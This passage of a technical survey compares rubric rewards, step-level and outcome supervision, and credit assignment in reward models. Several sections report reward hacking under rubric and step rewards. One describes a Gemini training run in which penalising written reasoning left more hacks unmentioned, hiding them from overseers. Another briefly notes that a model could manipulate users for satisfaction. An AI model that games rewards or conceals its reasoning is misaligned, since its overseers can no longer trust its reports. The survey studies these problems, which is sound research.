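Rubrics divide a judgement by criterion instead of by place in the text. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an informal argument that this could be more informative than an overall verdict. The accuracy gap between two responses affects an overall verdict only in proportion to accuracy's share of the total score. If that share is one fifth, then, other things being equal, estimating the gap equally well would take about 25 times as many overall verdicts as verdicts on accuracy alone.

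This assumes that a judge is as sensitive to one criterion as to the whole response. That was not true of the lawyers in JudgmentBench, whose rubric scores rarely separated good work from excellent work. However, most rubric training uses an AI judge, which can check many items cheaply.

#### The same judge with and without a checklist

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated checklists for 130,000 user requests. To find useful items, a language model read responses of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. The same model then scored two new responses from 0 to 100 on each item, with help from a program when code could check the item exactly. The researchers took a weighted average of each response's scores, labelled the response with the higher average as chosen, and trained a Qwen model with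 DPO.

The table compares this with other ways of choosing the winner. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general helpfulness. The FollowBench column shows how often a response met every requirement.

| Who or what chose the winner | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
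| AI judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a leading reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| AI judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Both AI judges in the table were the same model, so the checklist is the most likely reason for the difference between them. The checklist also beat Skywork on following instructions, but Skywork was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard and far ahead on AlpacaEval. The paper's title therefore overstates the result. Checklists were better for requests with explicit requirements, which are also the easiest to turn into a checklist.

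The item scores only determine which response is chosen and which is rejected, so the language model trains on ordinary preference pairs, without the scores. The checklist helped by improving the overall verdict, so these results don't show any benefit from training on separate parts.

#### Knowing the answer

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics directly in reinforcement learning, without turning them into pairs. Each question had its own rubric, which marked items as essential, important, optional or pitfalls to avoid. A language model usually wrote the rubrics from a reference answer, which gave the rubrics an advantage over a judge without one.

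The researchers tested how much that advantage mattered. The table shows scores on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians.

| Reward during training | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge gives a score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| AI judge reads a rubric, then gives a score from 1 to 10 | 32.0% | 35.9% |

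The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 with one. Access to the answer helped almost as much as the rubric. Human-written rubrics did about as well as those a model wrote from reference answers (34.8%).

HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so models trained on rubrics may have an advantage on it. On a multiple-choice science test, which isn't scored with rubrics, the rubric-trained model did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than one trained on plain scores. An AI judge gave the plain scores in both comparisons, so neither involves human preference labels.

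### When the parts do not add up

Adding up scores assumes, sometimes wrongly, that each part has the same value whatever the rest of the response contains. In the bread example, A's diagnosis is useful because it leads the baker to replace the yeast, but it achieves nothing if the baker then kills the new yeast in water at 60 °C. It would still get full marks if each sentence were scored separately. Some researchers have allowed for this. Wu and colleagues judged completeness only for the whole response, and Li and colleagues had GPT-4o score completeness and clarity in light of what came before.

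Sums also let a response make up for a serious fault with minor extras. Suppose a rubric for the bread question gives three points for naming dead yeast, three for a safe water temperature, and one each for a way to test yeast, kneading, room temperature and type of flour. If A names the cause and explains the test, it earns 4 points out of 10. Correcting the water temperature would raise this to 7, but so would adding a sentence each on kneading, room temperature and flour. Training on this score would therefore not favor the correction, and the extra sentences are easier to write.

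#### What happens in training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on medical questions. The researchers first edited answers from a small Qwen model to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, which was no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

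They then trained the model with the same criteria combined in different ways. In the table, coverage measures how well answers met detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness measures how well they met separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. An AI judge applied both sets of criteria.

| How the criteria became a reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
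|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Add up separate scores | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Group the criteria and require all in a group to hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Give one overall score after reading all the criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewrite the groups and add conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Shortening answers by about 42% left appropriateness almost unchanged at 27.1, so length wasn't the main cause of the decline.

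In the bread example, if the cause, temperature and test earned points only when all three were correct, A would get nothing for that group until it corrected the temperature. The correction would then earn 7 points, and the extra sentences only 3. Even with grouping, though, a model can still earn points from one group while failing another.

A single overall score did as well as the more elaborate groups. Gunjal and colleagues had also got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score. A list of parts can therefore improve a judgement even if nobody adds up scores for the parts.

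The objection to adding up scores is strong for medical advice, but changing how criteria are combined recovered only about a third to two-fifths of the lost appropriateness. Every version in the table remained well below the untrained model. Adding up scores also lowered appropriateness in science and general dialogue, but raised it in writing. In science, a single overall score recovered little of the loss, possibly because the criteria involved long derivations that were hard to judge together.

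#### What the criteria leave out

The criteria themselves may explain more of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) classified almost 13,000 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for including something. Only 8.6% went to avoiding something or to claims whose truth the judge had to check. During training, the share of "include" items that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance and truth-checking items they satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric weighted this way would reward A for its diagnosis and probably have no item for the wrong temperature.

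A total can also hide which items a response passed, because different patterns of passes and failures can earn the same reward, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They instead estimate quality from the whole pattern, accounting for how difficult each item is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. Training with this estimate scored 1.7 points higher than standard training on average across four test sets.

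*V-Rubrics* (2026) trains models that read images and text, and ties each rubric item's reward to a location in the response. The judge quotes the sentence that satisfied the item, and the reward applies only to the text up to the end of that sentence. A wrong temperature in A would therefore no longer share the diagnosis's reward if it came after the diagnosis, but it still would if it came before.

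Training on better example responses may be a simpler remedy than finding a better way to combine scores. In the medical experiment, fine-tuning the untrained model to imitate responses released with the rubrics raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3 and matched the best rubric-based reward on coverage. But on science questions, the same method lowered accuracy on a difficult multiple-choice test from 41.1% to 36.0%, while training with summed rubric scores raised it to 44.7%.

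## Feedback on each step of a solution

Mathematics, unlike medical advice, has an agreed rule for turning good and bad parts into one verdict, because a solution is sound only if every step is. Whether a step is right rarely depends on taste, and a program can compare the final answer with a known one. Solutions can still mix good and bad steps, so they are the clearest test of whether feedback on the parts works better than feedback on the whole. Process supervision trains a model on judgements of each step, while outcome supervision uses only a judgement of the final result.

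### A right answer from wrong steps

Suppose a bakery bakes five trays of 12 rolls, sells 20 rolls and packs the rest into bags of four. It fills 10 bags, since 60 − 20 = 40 and 40 ÷ 4 = 10. The table shows a faulty solution that also ends at 10.

| Step | Is the step right? | Outcome label, copied to every step | Step labels up to the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiply trays by rolls per tray | Yes | Correct | Correct |
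| 2. 5 × 12 = 50 | No, it is 60 | Correct | Wrong |
| 3. 50 − 20 = 40 | No, it is 30 | Correct | None |
| 4. 40 ÷ 4 = 10 bags | Yes | Correct | None |

Step 2's result is ten rolls too low, and a second error in step 3 cancels the first. The outcome label records only that the final answer, 10, is right, so a reward model trained on it gets two wrong calculations as examples of good work. The step labels record where the solution first goes wrong. The solution is good enough for someone who only needs the number of bags, but it would teach a child incorrect arithmetic.

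### The first comparisons

#### Grade-school problems

For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the model's final answer was wrong, and how often human annotators found a wrong step in solutions whose final answer was right. In one such solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still gave the right number of face masks.

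The table shows some of their results. The model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked the answer.

| How the model learned | What picked the answer | Wrong answer | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
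| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Rewarding final answers produced almost as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but more faulty reasoning. How much more is uncertain because annotators often disagreed about what counted as a wrong step. The 19.8% error rate is an average, and it would be 7.9% if both annotators had to mark an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

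Imitation also gives a model complete worked solutions, which contain much more information than step labels. The last two rows isolate the effect of the labels better, since the same model wrote the solutions and only the reward model changed. Step labels lowered each error rate by less than one percentage point. This isn't a strong test either, because Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions and built the second reward model by training the first one further.

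The reward model trained on outcomes had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time but outcome labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer.

That explanation holds only if wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers, which is true of easy problems but much less so of hard ones. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a benchmark of solutions that people checked step by step. Among the solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% had a faulty step in GSM8K, 18.8% in the competition problems from MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% in two sets of olympiad-level problems. The models that wrote the solutions are now old, but the pattern held for all of them. An outcome label is therefore a poorer guide to the reasoning on hard problems, where people most need a guide.

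#### PRM800K

The best-known evidence for step labels comes from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, and released them as PRM800K. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a step that was technically valid but a poor idea, so that the researchers could decide later how to treat them.

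The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 99% give a score of 90%. If one drops to 5%, the score falls to about 5%, however good the other nine are. Under this rule, Response A in the bread pair would score close to zero because of its water temperature. The rule allows no trade-offs, so no annotator or developer has to choose weights.

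The researchers tested the reward model trained on step labels by having it choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. It chose one with the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for a majority vote. Step labels thus improved the selection of correct final answers, even though outcome labels measure that correctness directly. However, the two reward models trained on different solutions, and the outcome model trained on many more.

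A smaller experiment removed that difference. Lightman and colleagues had their large step-trained model, instead of annotators, label the same solutions in two ways to train smaller reward models. One kind of label located the first error, while the other recorded only whether the solution contained an error. The smaller models did better when trained on the first kind. This is the closest thing in mathematics to a fair comparison of part-level and whole-response labels, since the same model labeled the same solutions. But that model labeled more consistently than human annotators do.

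#### After the first error

Annotators for PRM800K stopped labeling a solution at its first wrong step. This kept the work manageable and simplified the comparison with outcome labels. For a fully correct solution, step labels and outcome labels contain the same information. For a faulty one, the step labels add only the location of the first error.

In the bakery solution, the rule leaves steps 3 and 4 unlabelled, so the data don't record that step 3 is a second false calculation or that step 4 is a valid division. A solution with one slip in its first line gets the same labels as one that goes wrong there and never recovers. Uesato and colleagues also asked for the first major mistake, but they labelled every later step incorrect, because they counted a step as correct only if all the steps so far were correct. Errors often come early, so either rule can leave most steps in a long solution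 without a judgement of their own.

This matters little when choosing between complete solutions, since one wrong step is enough to reject a solution. It matters more when helping a student, who should learn that the method was sound but the multiplication was wrong.

### Labels from the chance of success

Checking steps by hand is slow, and *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label them without annotators. A language model writes several continuations from each step, and a program counts how many reach the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual formulas, where K is the number of continuations:

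soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, and 0 otherwise

Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on such labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using the reward model to pick among several finished solutions raised accuracy further, to 89.1% and 43.5%.

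These labels measure the model's chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a model writes eight continuations after "5 × 12 = 50". Seven subtract 20 correctly and end with 7.5 bags, and one corrects the error and reaches 10. The step gets a soft label of 1/8 and a hard label of 1. After "50 − 20 = 40", all eight continuations would probably reach 10, so this false calculation would get the highest possible soft label. All four steps get a hard label of 1. A sound step can also get a low label if it starts a method the model can't finish.

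#### Evidence from Qwen

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team found the same problem in practice. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they trained reward models on four sets of step labels. They tested each model on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or determine that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones. They also used each model to select the best of eight solutions, and checked the final answers.

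| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, from *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, from Qwen | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, even though their dataset was the smallest. The second and third rows compare the labels most directly because they use the same solutions, and there too, judging the steps worked better than counting successful continuations.

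The right-hand column gives nearly the opposite order, though the differences are small. Choosing a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty steps counts as a success, so a reward model that detects the fault is at a disadvantage. On the hardest set of problems, the model trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in only 1.2% of faulty solutions with right answers, compared with 28.2% for the model trained on human labels.

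None of the four reward models beat a simple majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time. So the advantage over voting that Lightman and colleagues found doesn't necessarily hold with a different model and only eight solutions.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping a solution only if the continuations and the judging model, both imperfect, agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data. A model of the same size, trained on a larger dataset filtered this way, had an F1 of 73.5 and found 56.0% of the errors behind right answers on the hardest problems. Requiring agreement helps because the two sources make different mistakes. For example, the judging model can reject "50 − 20 = 40" even if every continuation succeeds.

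### What outcome labels can teach in principle

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that having only outcome labels, rather than a label for each step, can be much less of a disadvantage than it seems. They assume that each step has a hidden reward and that the outcome label is the sum of these rewards. A developer can then fit a function that assigns a reward to every step, so that the sums match the recorded totals, and use its output as if it were step feedback.

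With high probability, these fitted rewards predict the average total score of a new model with an error of at most a constant times

√(H³ × C × log(m/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of labelled solutions, m is the number of candidate reward functions (one of which must be the true one), and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over every step in every situation, of how often the new model takes that step to how often the step appears in the data.

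Earlier analyses suggested that the data had to cover complete solutions, which is much harder. Suppose a task has 30 steps with two options each. The model that produced the data chose at random, and the new model always takes the first option. Each of the new model's steps appears in half of the data, so C is 2, but its complete solution appears only once in about a billion attempts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of labels needed is then on the order of 30³ × 2 = 54,000 instead of a billion. Learning from step labels also depends on C, so outcome labels are worse by at most a factor that grows as a power of H.

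#### Preference labels and ordinary text

The result extends to preference labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, including those used for DPO. The error bound gains a factor of V × e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. When V is 3, this factor is about 1,200, so the guarantee can require many more comparisons. Jia and colleagues regard this exponential growth as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model.

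If the score is a sum over steps and the data cover the relevant steps, enough varied verdicts on whole responses can replace step labels. This seriously challenges the view that a whole-response label loses essential information. The argument resembles the earlier one about recovering attribute weights from many varied pairs.

The coverage condition is hard to meet for ordinary text. The favourable count in the example assumes that different earlier steps can lead to the same situation, as different moves can lead to the same chess position. When a language model writes its thirtieth step, its situation includes the previous 29, so C also rises to a billion. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss how DPO works on text. The guarantee for step labels weakens in the same way, so the comparison between the two kinds of label still holds, but it no longer implies that either will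 work with a realistic amount of data. In practice, both depend on the model treating similar situations alike.

The theorem also concerns total scores. It doesn't guarantee that the fitted reward for each step is right, because credit can move from one step to the next without changing any total. In the bakery problem, the total depends only on whether the answer is 10, so a perfect fit would correctly predict full marks for the solution with two cancelling errors. Outcome labels can therefore be enough to train a model towards whatever the outcome measures, but not enough to teach it sound arithmetic.

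#### Adding up chances of success

Jia and colleagues also examined the labels that come from continuations. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success before it starts, and its chances after each of three steps are as follows.

| Solution | Chances after each step | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, wrong answer | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Y, right answer | 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 1.7 | +0.5 |

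Adding up the chances at each step ranks X above Y, because X looked promising for longer. Adding up the changes in chance from one step to the next ranks Y first, because the total is always the final result minus the starting chance. The sentence-level toxicity rewards in the previous section worked the same way.

Jia and colleagues prove that a reward based on changes in the chance of success has the same best policy as the original outcome reward, whichever model wrote the continuations. They also construct a case in which training on the chances themselves loses at least a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers can avoid this problem by changing the formula, but a change in the chance of success still does not measure whether a step is true, and the false step "50 − 20 = 40" would earn a large positive change.

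### Step feedback in practice since 2025

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 largely by rewarding correct final answers, and its 2025 report gave three reasons for not rewarding steps. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, a learned step reward is prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes extra resources. DeepSeek still considered reward models that score steps useful for ranking finished solutions.

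*VeriGate* (2026) also warns about hacking. It describes step reward models as vulnerable to bias and cautions that training directly on their scores can teach a model to exploit their quirks without reasoning any better.

Final-answer rewards don't work for proofs, because the statement to prove is known in advance and the derivation is what needs grading. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), DeepSeek trained a grader that lists the problems in a proof and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model checks that the listed problems are real, since a grader rewarded only for the right score could invent faults to justify it. The proof-writing model trains on a single score per proof, but the grader reads the steps to produce that score.

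*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to train a step checker without step labels. The checker writes out its reasoning about a solution, then predicts whether the final result is right, and is rewarded only for predicting correctly. Reasoning that catches real errors leads to better predictions, so training should strengthen it. This works only if the validity of the steps determines whether the result is right. The bakery solution reaches the right answer despite two false calculations, so a checker that rejected both and predicted that the answer was wrong would get no reward.

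Human step labels are still useful for locating errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new training method beat ordinary step supervision on ProcessBench by 9.2% under the same conditions. But a Qwen reward model trained on much more step-level data had the best overall score, and a model trained on automatic pseudo-labels did very badly.

Another option is to create errors whose location is known. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds faulty solutions with a controlled first error, using a program to check the logic (symbolic verification). This gives exact labels with little effort, although deliberate errors may differ from the ones models make on their own.

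Steps are harder to judge when a model acts as an agent, for example by calling software tools. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers estimate this from the eventual outcome. Its method uses a program to check each operation against a declared description of its inputs and outputs. It is hard for an action to pass this check without having the properties it covers, but an action can satisfy the description and still be a bad idea.

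### Penalties on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Feedback on the reasoning steps can make them less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

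Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

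In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though the affected run was small and not part of any production model. Google uses the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A step label is a judgment of the text of a step. If a student deletes a false line from a proof, a reader can find the gap, but a model that stops writing that it will take a shortcut can still take it, and the remaining text may look complete. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that written steps don't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning. Step feedback is safer when people will use the steps themselves than when they will treat the steps as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

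### Essays and advice

Some of this applies to prose too, because prose contains checkable claims. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) applies step scores to medical notes written by a language model. The reward model scores each entry. In one example, it gives very low scores to an invented neurologist referral and a wrong follow-up date. It also gives each medical problem a separate completeness score, which is low where the plan omits an MRI scan.

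The rule that one error makes the whole response wrong works poorly for writing such as essays. Later steps in a calculation usually depend on earlier ones, but an essay with a wrong date in its second paragraph may still make a good argument in its fifth. Stopping at the first error would leave most of that essay unlabelled, and multiplying the scores of its parts would reject the whole essay. A developer who gives up those rules must again decide how much weight to give each part.

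Some steps have no agreed standard of correctness. If someone asks whether to lend money to a brother, one annotator may find "ask him to sign an agreement" prudent and another may find it cold. More careful checking can settle a disagreement about 5 × 12, but it won't settle this one. Labels on such steps record preferences about smaller pieces of text, and the reasons for each preference are just as uncertain.

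Automatic labels need an outcome that a program can check. For advice, the nearest substitute is usually whether the user liked the answer. Sampling continuations from each sentence would then estimate the chance of that, and a flattering sentence could score well for the same reason as "50 − 20 = 40". Uesato and colleagues expected outcome and process feedback to diverge more outside mathematics, because manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction, whereas incorrect arithmetic rarely leads to a correct answer. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Process feedback, however, requires annotators who understand the steps.

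## What models learn from whole-response labels

Few annotators can check every step, so most feedback on prose is still one verdict on a whole response. Training has to use that verdict to adjust the probability of each word, and both standard methods begin by treating all words alike.

### How one label reaches every word

A language model writes in tokens. The log-probability of Response A is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

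log π(A) = log π(a₁) + log π(a₂) + … + log π(a_T)

Rafailov and colleagues derived the direction in which DPO moves the model's parameters when an annotator has chosen A over B:

β × σ(r(B) − r(A)) × [∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B)]

∇ stands for the change in parameters that would raise the quantity after it fastest, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Because log π(A) is a sum over A's tokens, the coefficient βσ(r(B) − r(A)) multiplies the term for every token of A equally, and its negative multiplies the term for every token of B. Both r values are zero at the start of training, so the coefficient is 0.05 when β is 0.1. The words that name dead yeast and the "60" in the advice that would kill the yeast both get +0.05, while all of B's true sentences get −0.05.

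Equal coefficients don't produce equal changes. The push on a token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token with a 90% probability gets a push of 0.1 units, and one with a 20% probability gets 0.8. If the model gave 60 °C a low probability, DPO will push up the score of that false temperature harder than the score of a diagnosis the model was already likely to write.

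If A and B open with the same sentence, the pushes on that sentence are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The coefficient also shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, falling to about a tenth of its starting value once A leads by three points. But it shrinks by the same factor for every part of both responses, good or bad.

RLHF has the same problem in a different form, since its one score comes at the end. In the simple version of RLHF that Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, use for comparison, each token gets this credit:

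credit for token t = r(A) − β × (drift from token t to the end)

Drift measures how much more probable the remaining tokens are under the current model than under the starting model. The score r(A) is the same for every token, and the drift term doesn't measure whether a sentence is true. Some versions of RLHF add a second network that predicts the final score from an unfinished response. They can then credit a sentence with the change in that prediction, but the second network still learns only from whole-response scores.

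One advantage of RLHF is that the language model writes many new responses, some with the false 60 °C and some with a safe temperature. Training will gradually eliminate the false temperature if the reward model scores the safe responses higher, which depends on whether it learned from its labels to penalize the false temperature.

### Why the errors might average out

Models learn from many pairs, so mistakes in assigning credit to parts of a response may cancel out. If a filler phrase appears in exactly one response of each of many pairs and doesn't affect the verdicts, the chosen response will contain it about half the time, and training will raise and lower its probability by roughly equal amounts. If a part makes responses lose, training will lower its probability overall.

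The less a part affects which response wins, the more data this takes. If responses that contain the part win 40% of the time, about 100 pairs are enough to put the net push two standard errors below zero. If they win 49% of the time, it takes about 10,000 pairs.

More data doesn't help if the bad part always comes with something that people like. In the earlier bread example, where only 30% of annotators know that 60 °C kills yeast, the response with the false temperature wins 80% of the votes. In a dataset of such pairs, extra labels only make it more certain that training will make the false temperature more likely. Pairs that differ only in the temperature have the opposite effect, since the response with the false one loses 60% of the time. Each of these contributes an average of −0.2 to the count, and each bread pair contributes +0.6. The temperature-only pairs would therefore have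 to outnumber the bread pairs by more than three to one for the first DPO updates to make the false temperature less likely.

Once the model has learned to favour the diagnosis and the clear prose, the bread pairs that A won have small coefficients in later updates, and those that A lost have large ones. In a logistic regression, these updates continue until each feature has its own weight, and even a modest share of pairs that differ only in the temperature is eventually enough to make the false temperature's weight negative.

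For a language model, this averaging requires long enough training, which ranged from one to 18 passes over the data in the experiments described below. The model must also represent the error separately from the good parts. A particular claim about yeast may occur in only a handful of pairs, so the averaging has to work on a broader category, such as false statements in general. To learn that false statements count against a response, the model must be able to distinguish them from true ones, and annotators must have recognised enough of them too.

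### Recovering sentence scores from whole-response labels

Qiu and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn to score sentences from ordinary preference labels. Their model scores the response after each sentence, and the sentence's reward is the change from the previous score. The response's total reward is a weighted sum of its sentence rewards, and training fits these totals to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model. The model also learns a weight for each sentence, because with equal weights the changes would add up to the final score minus the starting score, and the model would be an ordinary reward model.

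The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on about 64,000 pairs with AI-generated labels. They then used it to train a smaller language model and compared that model's answers with those of models trained in other ways. An AI judge picked the winners on 805 prompts, so each win rate is uncertain by nearly two percentage points.

| What the rival model trained on | Reward model's accuracy on RewardBench | Win rate of sentence rewards against it | The same, adjusted for length |
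|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 78.0% | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| A learned score for every token | 76.4% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Sentence rewards read off an ordinary reward model | 78.0% | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| The sentence rewards, added up into one score | 80.7% | 55.8% | 53.4% |

The sentence-level reward model ranked whole responses better than the ordinary one. But after adjustment for length, the language model trained with it was not clearly better than one trained with a single score per response. Scoring each sentence by the change in an ordinary reward model's score worked badly (third row), presumably because that model had never learned to judge unfinished answers.

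These figures don't show whether the sentence scores are right. Checking that would require comparing the scores with human ratings of the same sentences, and Qiu and colleagues give only an illustration. In an answer to a student thinking of dropping out, their model gave high scores to two practical suggestions and a low score to an unhelpful complaint. The best evidence that a model can learn to judge parts from labels on the whole is still Uesato and colleagues' outcome-trained reward model, which learned to check steps in easy mathematics. An error in that setting usually makes the final answer wrong, whereas annotators often choose a response that contains an error.

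### Length and formatting in reward models

Length and formatting are the best-documented cases of credit going to the wrong part. In experiments on three datasets, *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making responses longer. According to later work by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), preference data favour longer responses only slightly, but RLHF greatly amplifies that preference.

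A reward model can learn a strong formatting bias from a small share of its training labels. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting. The label favoured the bold version in 0.7% of the training pairs and the list version in 1.4%. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model trained on this data preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Filtering the data reduced the bias but substantially lowered the model's accuracy on RewardBench.

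These planted pairs differed only in formatting, so they taught a preference for bold text more efficiently than ordinary pairs do. The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to add a small number of pairs that differ only in accuracy. These might teach a reward model a lot about accuracy.

Some reward models now penalise length instead of favouring it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes tests on school mathematics questions, where correct answers can be short or long. An older reward model favoured the longer versions, while some of the best recent ones overcorrected and penalised them. The baseline reward models in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also gave clearly lower scores to longer mathematical answers.

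Correcting for length can go too far, because people sometimes want longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues of two ways to remove the effect of length, one that balances the data and one that splits the reward model's output in two. Both made scores less dependent on length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models usually rely on several surface features at once, each of which carries some information about quality, and that suppressing one shifts the pressure of training to the others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists some candidates, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, and words copied from the question.

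The most relevant tests set style against substance. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models are close to random on the hard part of one such benchmark, RM-Bench. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a similar test from real Arena votes, keeping pairs in which the voter rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. Such votes are valuable for training as well as testing, because the chosen response can't have won by being longer or more heavily formatted.

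### Adding pairs that isolate an attribute

If natural pairs don't vary enough, developers can create more varied pairs. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to add two kinds of examples to ordinary preference data.

The first kind changes one attribute that should matter. The language model lists such attributes for the question and rewrites a response to make it better or worse on one of them, changing as little else as possible. For the bread question, it might correct the temperature in Response A and label the corrected version as better.

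The second kind teaches the reward model what to ignore. The researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. If A and B are both attached to a question about bicycle repair, neither helps, so the reward model learns not to reward A for clear prose alone. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Moya and colleagues that also proposes training on ties as a remedy.

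Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, and with training on the original labels alone. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Original labels | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, reads both responses together | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 9B, Bradley–Terry scores | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 7B, reads both responses together | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
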